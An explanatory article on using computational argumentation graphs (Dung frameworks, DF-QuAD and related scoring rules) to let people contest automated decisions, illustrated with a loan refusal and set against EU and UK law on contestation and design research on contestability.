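# Computational argumentation as a way to challenge automated decisions

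## How an argument graph produces a verdict that can be challenged

Computational argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program represents information as arguments, records which arguments support or oppose others, and computes a conclusion from that record. Researchers have used it in recommender systems, in scheduling and to explain the output of machine-learning models. Some now propose using it to let people challenge decisions that software makes about them. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general case for this use.

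Organisations leave some decisions that matter to people, such as those about loans or job interviews, wholly or partly to a program. The decision subject is the person the decision is about, and the operator is the organisation that runs the system and answers for its decisions. A contestation is a challenge to a decision as wrong or unjustified, made in order to change it. A decision process has contestability if people can make such challenges and someone then assesses them and acts on the ones that succeed.

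Many automated decisions come from a statistical model that gives a layperson very little to dispute. The proposed alternative is to base the decision on an argument graph, which is an explicit set of arguments joined by attacks and supports. A fixed formula computes the verdict from this graph. Anyone who disagrees with the verdict can look for the argument responsible, then answer it, remove it or correct its score, and run the formula again.

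Leofante and colleagues illustrate the idea with an imaginary bank that lends only to people in continuous employment. Under its rules, a career break makes employment non-continuous, so the bank refuses a loan to an applicant who has taken one. When she learns why, she replies with evidence that her employer encouraged her to take the break for training.

### Arguments that attack one another

The mathematics goes back to Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), which sets out to formalise the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. Its example is a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first says the second's government is blocking negotiations by not recognising the first's government. The second replies that the first's government doesn't recognise the second's either. At this point neither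 can claim to have won. Then the first adds that the second's government is a terrorist one, which would justify not recognising it. Because nobody answers this attack on the second speaker's reply, the first speaker's opening argument stands again.

Dung's theory considers only how arguments relate to each other. He defines an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a relation specifying which arguments attack which. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set of arguments if the set attacks all of the argument's attackers. A set is admissible if none of its members attack each other and each member is acceptable with respect to the set.

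A slightly stronger form of the loan applicant's reply gives a chain of three arguments:

- A: grant the loan.
- B: employment was not continuous. (B attacks A.)
- C: the break was training the employer required. (C attacks B.)

Before the applicant replies, the framework contains only A and B. Nothing attacks B, so B is accepted, A is rejected, and the bank refuses the loan. The applicant's reply adds C, which attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so C is accepted and B is rejected. B was A's only attacker, so A is accepted again, although nobody has offered a new argument for the loan.

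Dung gives a procedure that does this for a framework of any size. It first accepts every argument that has no attackers. It then accepts every argument whose attackers are all attacked by arguments already accepted, and repeats this step until a round adds nothing. Dung calls the resulting set the grounded extension. In the loan chain, the first round accepts C, the second adds A, and the third adds nothing.

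A further reply can undo the restoration. Suppose the bank makes a fourth argument, that the employer's letter concerns a different period, and the applicant has no answer. This defeats C, which reinstates B and the refusal. A challenge in such a framework holds until someone raises a counterargument that goes unanswered.

Sometimes two arguments attack each other. Dung takes a stock example from logic: Richard Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and he was not a pacifist because he was a Republican. Neither argument is free of attackers, so the grounded extension is empty and a cautious reasoner accepts neither. Dung also defines preferred extensions, which are admissible sets that no further argument could enlarge, and here there are two of them, one for each conclusion. So a list of arguments and attacks does not fix a verdict by itself. Somebody has to choose the evaluation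 rule, the fixed procedure that computes which arguments stand. (The literature calls it a semantics.)

This framework is rather coarse for loan decisions. An unanswered attack defeats its target whether the objection is serious or trivial. Because attack is the only relation, the framework also cannot represent the fact that the applicant's income covers the repayments as support for approval.

### Supports and scores

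Later researchers added supports alongside the attacks, which made the graph "bipolar", and numbers, which made it "quantitative". The full argument graph is therefore called a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, define it as a set of arguments, an attack relation, a support relation that shares no pair of arguments with the attack relation, and a function that gives every argument a base score from 0 to 1.

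An argument's base score is its strength before its attackers and supporters are taken into account, and its final strength is its strength afterwards. Both range from 0 to 1. The verdict depends on the final strength of one argument in the graph, called the topic argument, which is usually compared with a threshold. Freedman and colleagues, who use argument graphs to check factual claims, accept a claim when its final strength exceeds 0.5. They chose this threshold because it suited the task and did not tune it.

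Base scores can come from several sources. Potyka (2018), in *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems*, suggests that the score for an expert's opinion could start from the share of that expert's past assessments that turned out true. Freedman and colleagues get their scores from a language model. A bank might use loan-default statistics or its lending policy. The evaluation rule does not check the scores, so a badly chosen one directly affects the verdict. Some graphs also give each attack and support an edge weight, a number from 0 to 1 for how much that link counts. Yin, Potyka and colleagues, in *Contestability in Edge-Weighted Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, show that setting every weight to 1 gives the same strengths as having no weights.

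The loan decision can be represented as an argument graph, with illustrative scores. The topic argument is "grant the loan", with a base score of 0.5, so the bank starts neutral. "Employment was not continuous" attacks it, with a base score of 0.8, and "Income covers the repayments" supports it, with a base score of 0.6. The bank lends if the final strength of the topic argument is above 0.5.

### The DF-QuAD rule

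*Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026), one of several recent papers that work with the same two evaluation rules, lists both among the most popular. One is DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate), which Rago, Toni and colleagues published in 2016 in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates*. They designed it to repair an earlier rule, QuAD, which engineers had used to compare design options. Under QuAD, an option with very strong attackers and no supporters could have a strength of 0, and adding a single very weak supporter could abruptly raise it to a fairly high value. Rago and colleagues allow that such jumps may suit some uses, but the jumps would suit contestation badly, since a decision subject could overturn a well-founded refusal with a remark of almost no weight.

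DF-QuAD works in two steps. The first combines all the attackers of an argument into one number, and all its supporters into another. For attackers with final strengths v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, the combined attack is

1 − (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × … × (1 − vₙ)

and it is 0 if there are no attackers. The same formula gives the combined support. Two attackers of 0.8 and 0.5, for instance, combine to 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Each further attacker closes part of the remaining gap to 1, and the total never passes 1.

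The second step compares the two sides. Write b for the base score, a for the combined attack and s for the combined support. Then the final strength is

- b − b × (a − s), if a is at least as large as s;
- b + (1 − b) × (s − a), if s is larger.

The stronger side moves the base score towards 0 or 1 by a fraction of the available distance equal to the difference in strength between the sides. If the sides are equal, the base score does not change.

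The calculation starts with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters, whose final strength is their base score, and moves up to the topic argument. Yin and colleagues note that one pass is enough when no chain of attacks and supports leads from an argument back to itself. If there are such loops, the program has to repeat the calculation, and in some known cases the strengths never settle on fixed values. The loan graph has no loops. The rule involves no chance, so the applicant, the bank and a court will get the same result if they start from the same graph and base scores, and they can check it with a pocket calculator.

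In the loan graph, each side has a single argument, so the combined attack is 0.8 and the combined support is 0.6. The attack is stronger by 0.2, so the final strength of "grant the loan" is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40, and the bank refuses the loan.

Rago, Čyras and Toni prove in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation* that, with a base score of exactly 0.5, the two cases reduce to a single formula, 0.5 + 0.5 × (s − a). The bank therefore lends whenever the combined support exceeds the combined attack, and an applicant who wants the refusal reversed has to raise the support or lower the attack until it does.

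### Three changes to the loan graph

She can do so in at least three ways, and each makes a different claim about what went wrong.

| Change | Final strength of "employment was not continuous" | Final strength of "grant the loan" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.40 | Refuse |
| Add the rebuttal "the break was training the employer required" (0.7) | 0.24 | 0.68 | Grant |
| Remove the attack | No longer counts | 0.80 | Grant |
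| Lower the attacker's base score to 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | Grant |

In the rebuttal, the applicant concedes the break in employment but disputes the conclusion the bank draws from it. The rebuttal attacks "employment was not continuous" and reduces its strength to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.24. Support now exceeds attack by 0.36, so the topic argument rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.68. This is a graded form of Dung's restoration, because the objection keeps some of its strength, whereas it lost all of it in the chain of three arguments. Any rebuttal stronger than 0.25 would have produced a loan, since it would have reduced the objection to below 0.6.

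To have the attack removed, she has to make a stronger claim, that the objection should never have counted against her. She might argue that the bank mixed up two customers' files and she never took a career break, or that the bank should not have considered career breaks. Removing the attack leaves only the support of 0.6, so the result is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80.

An applicant who asks for a lower base score accepts that the bank can fairly consider a break, but argues that the bank gives it too much weight. With a base score of 0.5 for the break, the attack is slightly weaker than the support, and the result is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, which is just enough for the loan.

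Real refusals often rest on more than one reason, so a good rebuttal of one may not be enough. Suppose the graph also contained the attacker "existing debts are high", with a strength of 0.5. The combined attack would be 0.9, and the topic argument would have a strength of 0.35. The rebuttal about training would still reduce the first attacker to 0.24, but the two attackers would combine to 0.62, slightly more than the support. The topic argument's final strength would be 0.49, and the loan would still be refused even though the applicant was right about the break.

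Potyka points out an extreme case of this, in which at least one attacker has a strength of 1. The combined attack is then 1, regardless of the other attackers. If the bank scored the debts at 1, the topic argument would have a strength of 0.30 with or without the rebuttal. Scores close to 1 have nearly the same effect. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026) compares rules and finds that under DF-QuAD, one attacker with such a score almost completely determines the strength of its target.

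Potyka's quadratic energy model, the other popular rule, avoids this saturation by adding strengths. It subtracts the total strength of the attackers from that of the supporters. If the difference has size x, the base score moves x² / (1 + x²) of the way to 1 when the supporters are stronger, or to 0 when the attackers are. This gives 0.48 on the original loan graph and 0.502 with the rebuttal. The verdicts match those of DF-QuAD, but the approval, which DF-QuAD scores at 0.68, now barely passes.

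### Contestation, explanation and recourse

Suppose the bank tells the applicant that her career break outweighed her income. This explanation leaves the refusal in place, so its use to her depends on what she can do next. *Designing for Contestation* (2021), which draws on administrative law, treats information about the decision and how the operator reached it as a basis for the decision subject's challenge.

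How much explanation she needs depends on what she wants to challenge. Leofante and colleagues point out that someone can object to an outcome without knowing the reasons for it, but must see the reasoning to challenge it. They imagine a second applicant, whose break was parental leave. If the bank tells him only that "career breaks" counted against him, he can object to the use of that feature. If it shows him the rule that any break makes employment discontinuous, he can make the much stronger objection that the rule is biased against people who take parental leave.

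Recourse is advice on what a person could change about themselves to get a different decision, on the assumption that the current one is correct. It often takes the form of a counterfactual explanation, a description of how the output would change if some of the inputs were different. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the example of a loan that the lender would have approved if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. For the applicant with the training break, recourse might mean working for some years without interruption and then applying again. That is poor advice for someone whose employer required the break, because there was nothing wrong with her record.

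Huang and Grote distinguish recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contestation, which aims to change a past one. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish them by what the person believes about the decision. A rejected loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts that she would not have repaid the loan, and tries to change both that fact and the verdict. If she contests the rejection, she maintains that she would have repaid the loan and wants the verdict corrected.

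The second way of making the distinction matters more for argument graphs, because the arithmetic doesn't reflect the difference. Raising the score of "income covers the repayments" from 0.6 to 0.9 brings the topic argument to 0.55. If the applicant has found a better-paid job since the refusal, this change is recourse, and the refusal was correct when the bank made it. If the bank misread her payslip, the same change is a contestation, and the refusal was wrong from the start. A system that only recomputes strengths cannot tell these cases apart, so someone has to record the claim behind the change and whether it was already true on the day of the decision.

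Leofante and colleagues doubt that counterfactual explanations can also serve as a way to contest a decision, because these methods do not account for the possibility that the decision is mistaken, allow no follow-up questions, and do not show the steps that led to the output. Huang and Grote reach a similar view, finding counterfactuals inefficient for detecting errors in data or computation. They propose letting decision subjects test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. An argument graph allows something similar, but the applicant can change the reasons and the links between them as well as the facts about herself.

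Freiesleben and colleagues go further, arguing that the standard explanation methods, even combined with sound human intuition, can show only that the model errs on some case similar to a person's, which is a weak reason to overturn the decision in that person's own case. They identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade an operator by its own standards: equally well-supported models that disagree about the person, wrong information about her, and relevant evidence that the system neglected. The misread payslip is wrong information, and the training requirement is neglected evidence, which the rebuttal adds to the graph so that the calculation can use it. Disagreement between models has no obvious place in the loan graph, which contains reasons for and against lending but nothing about the other models the bank might have chosen.

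The rebuttal and the corrected payslip are both local contestations, because each would change one decision. A global contestation would change the shared reasoning that later decisions use. In Leofante and colleagues' example, a bank manager or regulator might object to the definition of continuous employment, and the bank might respond by adding an exception for training and parental leave. Huang and Grote distinguish contestation from the larger question of justification, which is whether it is defensible to use the model at all, for the whole population it assesses. Developers and operators bear the burden of proof for justification, whereas in a contestation the decision subject has to find the error.

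Redress is the correction of the decision, or of the process behind it, after a contestation succeeds. Huang and Grote's definition of contestability requires only that the decision subject have enough information as a basis for demanding that the operator revoke the decision. Leofante and colleagues require more: explanations, a contester with grounds, some means for the two sides to interact, and a method of redress. The loan graph supplies the explanations and gives the contester a place to enter the grounds. But the result of 0.68 does not change the decision unless the bank accepts the rebuttal, agrees that it deserves a score of 0.7, and withdraws the refusal. No evaluation rule can make the bank do any of these things.

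## The right to contest an automated decision in law

In the European Union, the main law here is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016, which governs how organisations use personal data and includes a right to contest certain automated decisions. To use that right, a person first has to find out how the operator reached its decision. An Austrian dispute over a cheap phone contract led to a ruling in 2025 on what the operator has to tell them.

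### The refused phone contract

A mobile phone company in Austria refused to give a customer, whom the court papers call CK, a €10-a-month contract, saying that her credit standing was too low. The company relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which specialises in them. The refusal was hard to understand because CK's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case.

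CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, and the dispute moved on to the courts. She relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. An Austrian court found in a final decision that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. The firm had failed to give CK this information or, at the very least, to explain properly why it couldn't.

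CK had won, but it was still unclear what Dun & Bradstreet had to give her. When she tried to enforce the decision, the Administrative Court of Vienna referred that question to the CJEU, which ruled on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. In such a referral, the CJEU interprets EU law and the national court then decides the dispute.

The CJEU answered that the "controller" must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. "Controller" is the GDPR's word for the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. It is usually the operator, and here it was Dun & Bradstreet. Handing over the algorithm does not satisfy this duty, because an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible enough to serve as an explanation. The Vienna court had leaned towards a more technical list of disclosures, including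 the mathematical formula behind the score. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* summarises the result as allowing the company to keep its algorithm to itself but requiring the company to explain it.

The CJEU also said it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Such a counterfactual explanation would let CK see how close she came to a different decision, but not whether the firm had her income right. The other half of the court's answer, that she must learn which data the firm used, would help her more in checking the income figure.

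According to the subtitle of the court's press release, the explanation must enable the person affected to understand and challenge the decision. In the judgment, the court reasons that the GDPR's rights to express a view and to contest a decision would not fully serve their purpose if people could not first learn the reasons behind it.

### Trade secrets

A scoring company has a motive to keep its method secret, since a competitor could copy a published one. The Austrian provision at issue, which datenschutz notizen identifies as Section 4(6) of the Data Protection Act, normally excluded the right of access when access would compromise a trade secret of the controller or someone else.

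The CJEU held that the GDPR precludes such a blanket rule. A controller that believes the information contains trade secrets or protected data about other people must submit it to the supervisory authority or court. That body then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

So a company can no longer refuse to explain a decision simply by invoking secrecy. But CK may not see everything the judge sees, so she may have to contest an assessment she knows only in part. She also had to litigate to get this far, and the litigation was entirely about the explanation. Neither the final Austrian decision nor the CJEU's ruling settled whether she should have been given the phone contract.

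### Which decisions Article 22 covers

Article 22 of the GDPR contains the right to contest an automated decision. Its first paragraph gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which is the use of personal data to evaluate, for example, someone's reliability or economic situation. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the loan applicant with the training break would be covered if no bank employee took part in refusing her.

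The GDPR doesn't define "solely". In 2018 the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, issued guidelines under which an operator cannot escape Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the program produces. The employee's involvement counts only if she has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

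Article 22 is in effect a prohibition with three exceptions. A solely automated decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has given explicit consent. A bank would normally rely on the contract or on consent. In those two cases, Article 22(3) obliges the controller to protect the person's rights and interests, and sets a minimum of three safeguards:

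- the right to obtain human intervention by the controller;
- the right to express her point of view;
- the right to contest the decision.

If a national law authorises the decision, that law must provide its own suitable safeguards, which need not be the three in Article 22(3). The right to contest in Article 22(3) is therefore a condition on decisions that an operator is allowed to automate. A person subject to a decision that falls under none of the exceptions can make the more basic objection that the operator should not have automated it at all.

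### Scores that others rely on

Article 22 seems to assume that the same organisation processes the data and makes the decision. In CK's case, Dun & Bradstreet supplied the assessment and the phone company refused the contract. Each could try to pass responsibility to the other. Dun & Bradstreet could point out that it had refused nobody, and the phone company could say that it did not know how Dun & Bradstreet had calculated the score.

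The CJEU had dealt with this arrangement on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency. The case was the court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). A lender had refused someone credit on the basis of a SCHUFA score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind the score and to erase data (Thomas Helbing, *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*). The dispute reached the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

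SCHUFA argued that calculating a score was not itself an automated decision, because any harm came from the independent decision of whoever used the score. The CJEU disagreed. As quoted in National Law Review, it held that calculating a score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low, so in practice the score determined the outcome. The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender had made a decision, the agency would not have owed the applicant an explanation, and the lender would generally have lacked the information to give one.

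Boardman concludes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the agency, and not just the lender, therefore has to comply with Article 22. This makes Dun & Bradstreet answerable to CK. However, the court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on the score, and a lender whose employee weighs it as one consideration among several may not meet the test. Even if CK successfully contests her assessment with Dun & Bradstreet, the firm can correct the assessment, but only the phone company can offer her a contract, and the SCHUFA judgment does not oblige the phone company to reconsider.

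### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 covers some decisions that Article 22 does not. It applies when a "deployer", meaning an organisation that uses an AI system, bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain from the deployer clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are high-risk, as the European leasing industry body Leaseurope notes in its summary of the rules.

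Article 86 is not limited to decisions made solely by automated means, so a lender still owes the applicant an explanation when a loan officer reads the program's output and makes up her own mind. In other respects Article 86 offers less than the GDPR. It contains no right to be heard, to have a person review the decision or to contest it. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so someone in CK's position would gain little from it.

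It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the date the article would start to apply, and Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* still shows that date. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force a week before then. Its main purpose was to give companies more time to comply with the rules on high-risk systems. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the compliance deadline for the systems in Annex III has moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

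The amending regulation, which Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces from the Official Journal, does not list Article 86 among its amendments, so the right has formally applied since August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part of the Act, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. One could argue that a credit-scoring system is already covered because it is "listed in Annex III", or that no system in Annex III is legally high-risk until December 2027 and the right covers no systems until then.

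The rule for older systems supports the second reading. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems already in service before Chapter III takes effect only if the design of those systems changes significantly from that date on. A private bank that put a scoring system into service in 2026 and did not significantly change its design would apparently owe no explanation under Article 86 even in 2028. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The amending regulation does not directly address the effect on Article 86, so the question will probably stay open until a court or the European Commission answers it.

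### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission published a separate proposal to amend the GDPR itself, including Article 22. The Commission wanted to replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of the circumstances in which an operator may make them. It also wanted to let an operator treat automation as necessary for a contract even when a human could have made the decision. The second change would have mattered more to borrowers, since almost any bank could employ people to assess loans.

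The governments of the member states, negotiating through the Council of the EU, appear to have dropped both ideas early. The Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) is dated 20 February. In March, the digital rights network EDRi reviewed the Council's first draft in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) and welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to the structure of Article 22.

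The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists the GDPR changes in that position, including new wording on pseudonymised data, scientific research and the deadline for reporting data breaches. It lists no change to Article 22, which is consistent with the earlier draft, although a summary is weaker evidence than the legal text. Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament also adopts a position, and it had not done so by 24 November, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Until the two institutions agree on a text, Article 22 applies as the EU adopted it in 2016.

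### The UK safeguards

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 later replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026.

The new articles largely remove the prohibition. An organisation in the UK can now make significant decisions solely by automated means on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, if it has safeguards in place. The stricter approach still applies to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

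The safeguards in Article 22C require the organisation to give the person information about the decision, and to enable her to make representations about it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The last three closely follow Article 22(3) of the EU regulation. The duty to give information is an addition, but the article does not expressly require that information to include reasons.

UK law defines a solely automated decision more clearly than EU law does. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Article 22D lets a government minister make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement and what the safeguards must contain, so both can change without a new Act. UK courts may take account of the SCHUFA judgment, but it does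 not bind them because the CJEU gave it after the UK left the EU.

The AI Principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, are not legally binding. Under Principle 1.3, those who develop or use AI should provide information that enables people adversely affected by a system to challenge its output.

### The duties and what they leave open

Between them, these laws impose five separate duties on an operator, and only some of the laws impose all five.

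| Duty | EU GDPR | EU AI Act | UK GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice: tell people that it uses automated decisions | Articles 13 to 15 | Article 26(11), from December 2027 for Annex III systems | Articles 13 to 15 and 22C |
| Reasons: explain the decision | Article 15(1)(h) | Article 86, start date unclear | Article 15(1)(h); Article 22C requires "information" |
| Hearing: let the person state her case | Article 22(3) | None | Article 22C |
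| Human review: have a person look at the decision | Article 22(3) | None | Article 22C |
| Possible change of outcome | Implied by the right to contest | None | Implied by the right to contest |

An operator can perform one of these duties and neglect another. Dun & Bradstreet could send CK a model explanation and then ignore her reply. A bank could invite the loan applicant to comment and let a program process the comments. It could also assign a human reviewer who has no power to alter the outcome, although under the Working Party's guidelines the reviewer should have "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". Those guidelines are persuasive but not binding, and Article 22(3) does not specify the reviewer's rank, training or independence from whoever designed the system.

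The GDPR is more precise about time. Under Article 12, a controller has one month to tell someone what it has done about her request, and can take up to two more if the matter is complex. If it decides to do nothing, it must give its reasons within the first month and tell her that she can complain to the data protection authority or go to court. The GDPR does not specify whether she should be heard before the automated decision or only afterwards.

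The largest omission is the standard by which a challenge succeeds. Neither Article 22(3) nor its UK counterpart specifies what a person has to show, how strong her evidence must be, or what the operator must do once she has met that standard. Suppose the loan applicant sends the bank her employer's letter about the training. The bank has to accept the letter and have an employee consider it. If the employee reads it carefully, decides that the break still counts against her despite the training, and confirms the refusal, it is hard to identify any requirement of Article 22(3) that the bank has breached. The article doesn't specify whether the employee should decide the application afresh or only look for clear mistakes, and an applicant might well win under the first approach and lose under the second.

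The law offers a firmer basis for contesting errors of fact. Article 16 of the GDPR entitles people to have inaccurate personal data corrected without undue delay, so a bank that misread a payslip must correct the figure. However, the article does not expressly require the bank to retake the decision. No such rule supports an objection to the weight the bank gives to career breaks, unless the applicant can bring it under another body of law, such as discrimination law.

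The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers the right to obtain an explanation, state their view and request a review of both the credit assessment and the lending decision. The right applies whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing, a much lower bar than "solely". But the directive also does not specify when the review should end in a loan.

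Neither of the two CJEU judgments addressed which grounds should reverse a decision, because CK and the SCHUFA applicant both asked about their data and how the agencies had used it. The law thus leaves that question largely to operators and to any court that later reviews them. Freiesleben and colleagues try to specify those grounds with three kinds of evidence, but operators have no legal duty to adopt them.

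## What design research asks for and how people respond

The law requires some operators to let people contest decisions, but it leaves most of the procedure up to the operators. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use software, have tried to work out what that procedure should be. They disagree mainly about when a person should be able to intervene. Some describe contestation as a review after the decision, some as correction while the system is in use, and others as a say in how the operator builds it.

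The loan applicant with the training break would have a different role under each approach. With a review, she would write to the bank after the refusal and an employee would look at her case again. With correction during use, she could answer the objection about continuous employment before the bank decided. With a say in the design, borrowers or their representatives would help decide whether career breaks should count at all.

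### Review after the decision

In April 2019 the Australian government asked for comments on eight voluntary principles for AI. One was that people affected by an algorithm must have an efficient process for challenging its use or output. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed the 65 published responses that used words such as "appeal" or "redress". These responses came from companies, universities, public bodies, community groups and individuals.

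Most respondents had something like an appeal in mind. The operator tells the person about the decision, explains it and gives her a clear way to request a review. Someone then reviews the decision and tells her the result, which she may be able to contest again. None of the respondents specified how she should make the request, such as through a website or by letter.

Respondents broadly agreed that the principle should cover decisions with a significant impact, although one consumer research body asked who would decide what counts as significant. Many thought the phrase "use or output" was too narrow and wanted people to be able to challenge the training data, the decision rules, the part played by any human decision-maker, and discrimination against whole groups. Several conceded that an individual would struggle to challenge the design of a complex and secret system.

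Partly for that reason, some respondents wanted to allow class actions, and to let lawyers, government bodies and other groups contest a decision on someone's behalf. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner suggested also letting people contest an algorithm that might affect them in the future.

Respondents mostly proposed reviewing automated decisions through procedures that already exist for human decisions. The Law Council of Australia wanted challenges to government decisions to go first to an internal review, then to an independent regulator and finally to a court. For decisions by private companies, it proposed internal dispute resolution followed by a regulator. Internal review is practical because the operator can usually reverse its own decision, but Adobe pointed out that it could burden small businesses. Courts are independent but slow and expensive.

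Lyons and colleagues question whether these procedures suit algorithms, because their designers had human errors and biases in mind. A reviewer can check the input data, but it is less clear whether she should also examine how the algorithm works or make an entirely new decision, and which rules a new decision should follow. National Australia Bank's response raised the related problem that a decision remade by a human may not be reproducible. An argument graph would solve only part of this problem, since two reviewers may give the employer's letter different scores.

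Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which Lyons and colleagues discuss, shows how little individual reviews can achieve against a faulty system. For four years the government automatically compared welfare payments with tax returns and sent people debt notices, which pressed them to prove that they owed nothing. Some of them went to the administrative appeals tribunal, which overturned debts for reasons that applied to the whole system, but the government kept using it. The government did not concede that the system was unlawful or agree to refund people until after a class action. The successful appeals had helped the people who brought them, but many others never contested their notices.

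An appeals process can make reform less likely. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, has reported that governments resist wider oversight by arguing that existing appeals processes are enough to correct any errors.

### Correction during use

An early alternative came from Tad Hirsch and colleagues, who worked on a tool that evaluates how psychotherapists deliver therapy. As Lyons and colleagues explain, the therapist in this 2017 project is both the expert who uses the system and the person it assesses. Hirsch and colleagues worried that someone might use its output "as a blunt assessment tool". They wanted therapists to be able to correct errors and record their disagreement with the system, and proposed four design strategies:

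- test the model to make it more accurate;
- make its output legible, with explanations, confidence scores and a way to trace how the system reached a result;
- train the people who use it;
- monitor it continuously for systemic problems.

Only the second strategy gives the therapist material she can use in a particular objection. Testing and monitoring reduce the number of errors she has to find, and training helps her recognise them.

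The therapist's expertise matters a great deal here. She was in the room during the session and knows what good therapy looks like, so she can dispute both the facts and the standard. The loan applicant knows why she took her career break, but she probably doesn't know how often people with career breaks default on loans. If the bank let her edit its argument graph, she could readily add the rebuttal about training but would have little basis for arguing that the objection's base score should be 0.5 instead of 0.8.

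Interactive contestation has often been designed for professionals. In the Australian consultation, the health organisations that considered contesting an output within the system had clinicians in mind, not patients. Similarly, a bank could let its loan officers correct the program, which might improve its decisions but would give borrowers no way to take part.

### A say in the design

In *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019), Marco Almada argues that it is unclear which decisions are covered by the right to human intervention in data protection law, that people may lack the information they need to use this right, and that the person who intervenes may introduce new biases. He proposes "contestability by design", which makes the means of contesting a decision a requirement at every stage of a system's life.

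According to Lyons and colleagues, Almada recommends involving a representative sample of the people with a stake in an automated decision system while developers are still designing it. These people could spot risks early, which should leave fewer decisions to contest later. He also suggests that a trusted third party's algorithm could review decisions automatically.

Almada sets a modest minimum requirement for a system that is contestable by design. *Designing for Contestation* quotes him as saying that the system should let users and third parties "effectively seek human intervention in a given automated decision". A bank might meet this requirement by having a competent employee reconsider a loan applicant's case.

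Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, agrees that the right to contest should shape how engineers build a system. Sarra describes contestation as an exchange of arguments in which the decision subject gives reasons and the organisation has to answer them. On this account, the right goes beyond human intervention or a general objection to the outcome. An employee who reads a rejected applicant's letter and confirms the refusal without comment has intervened, but has not answered the applicant's reasons.

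Sarra's account is the closest of these to the idea behind argument graphs, which record which argument answers which. But a program can show how it reached a decision without being able to justify the lending policy behind it, so someone at the bank would still have to do that.

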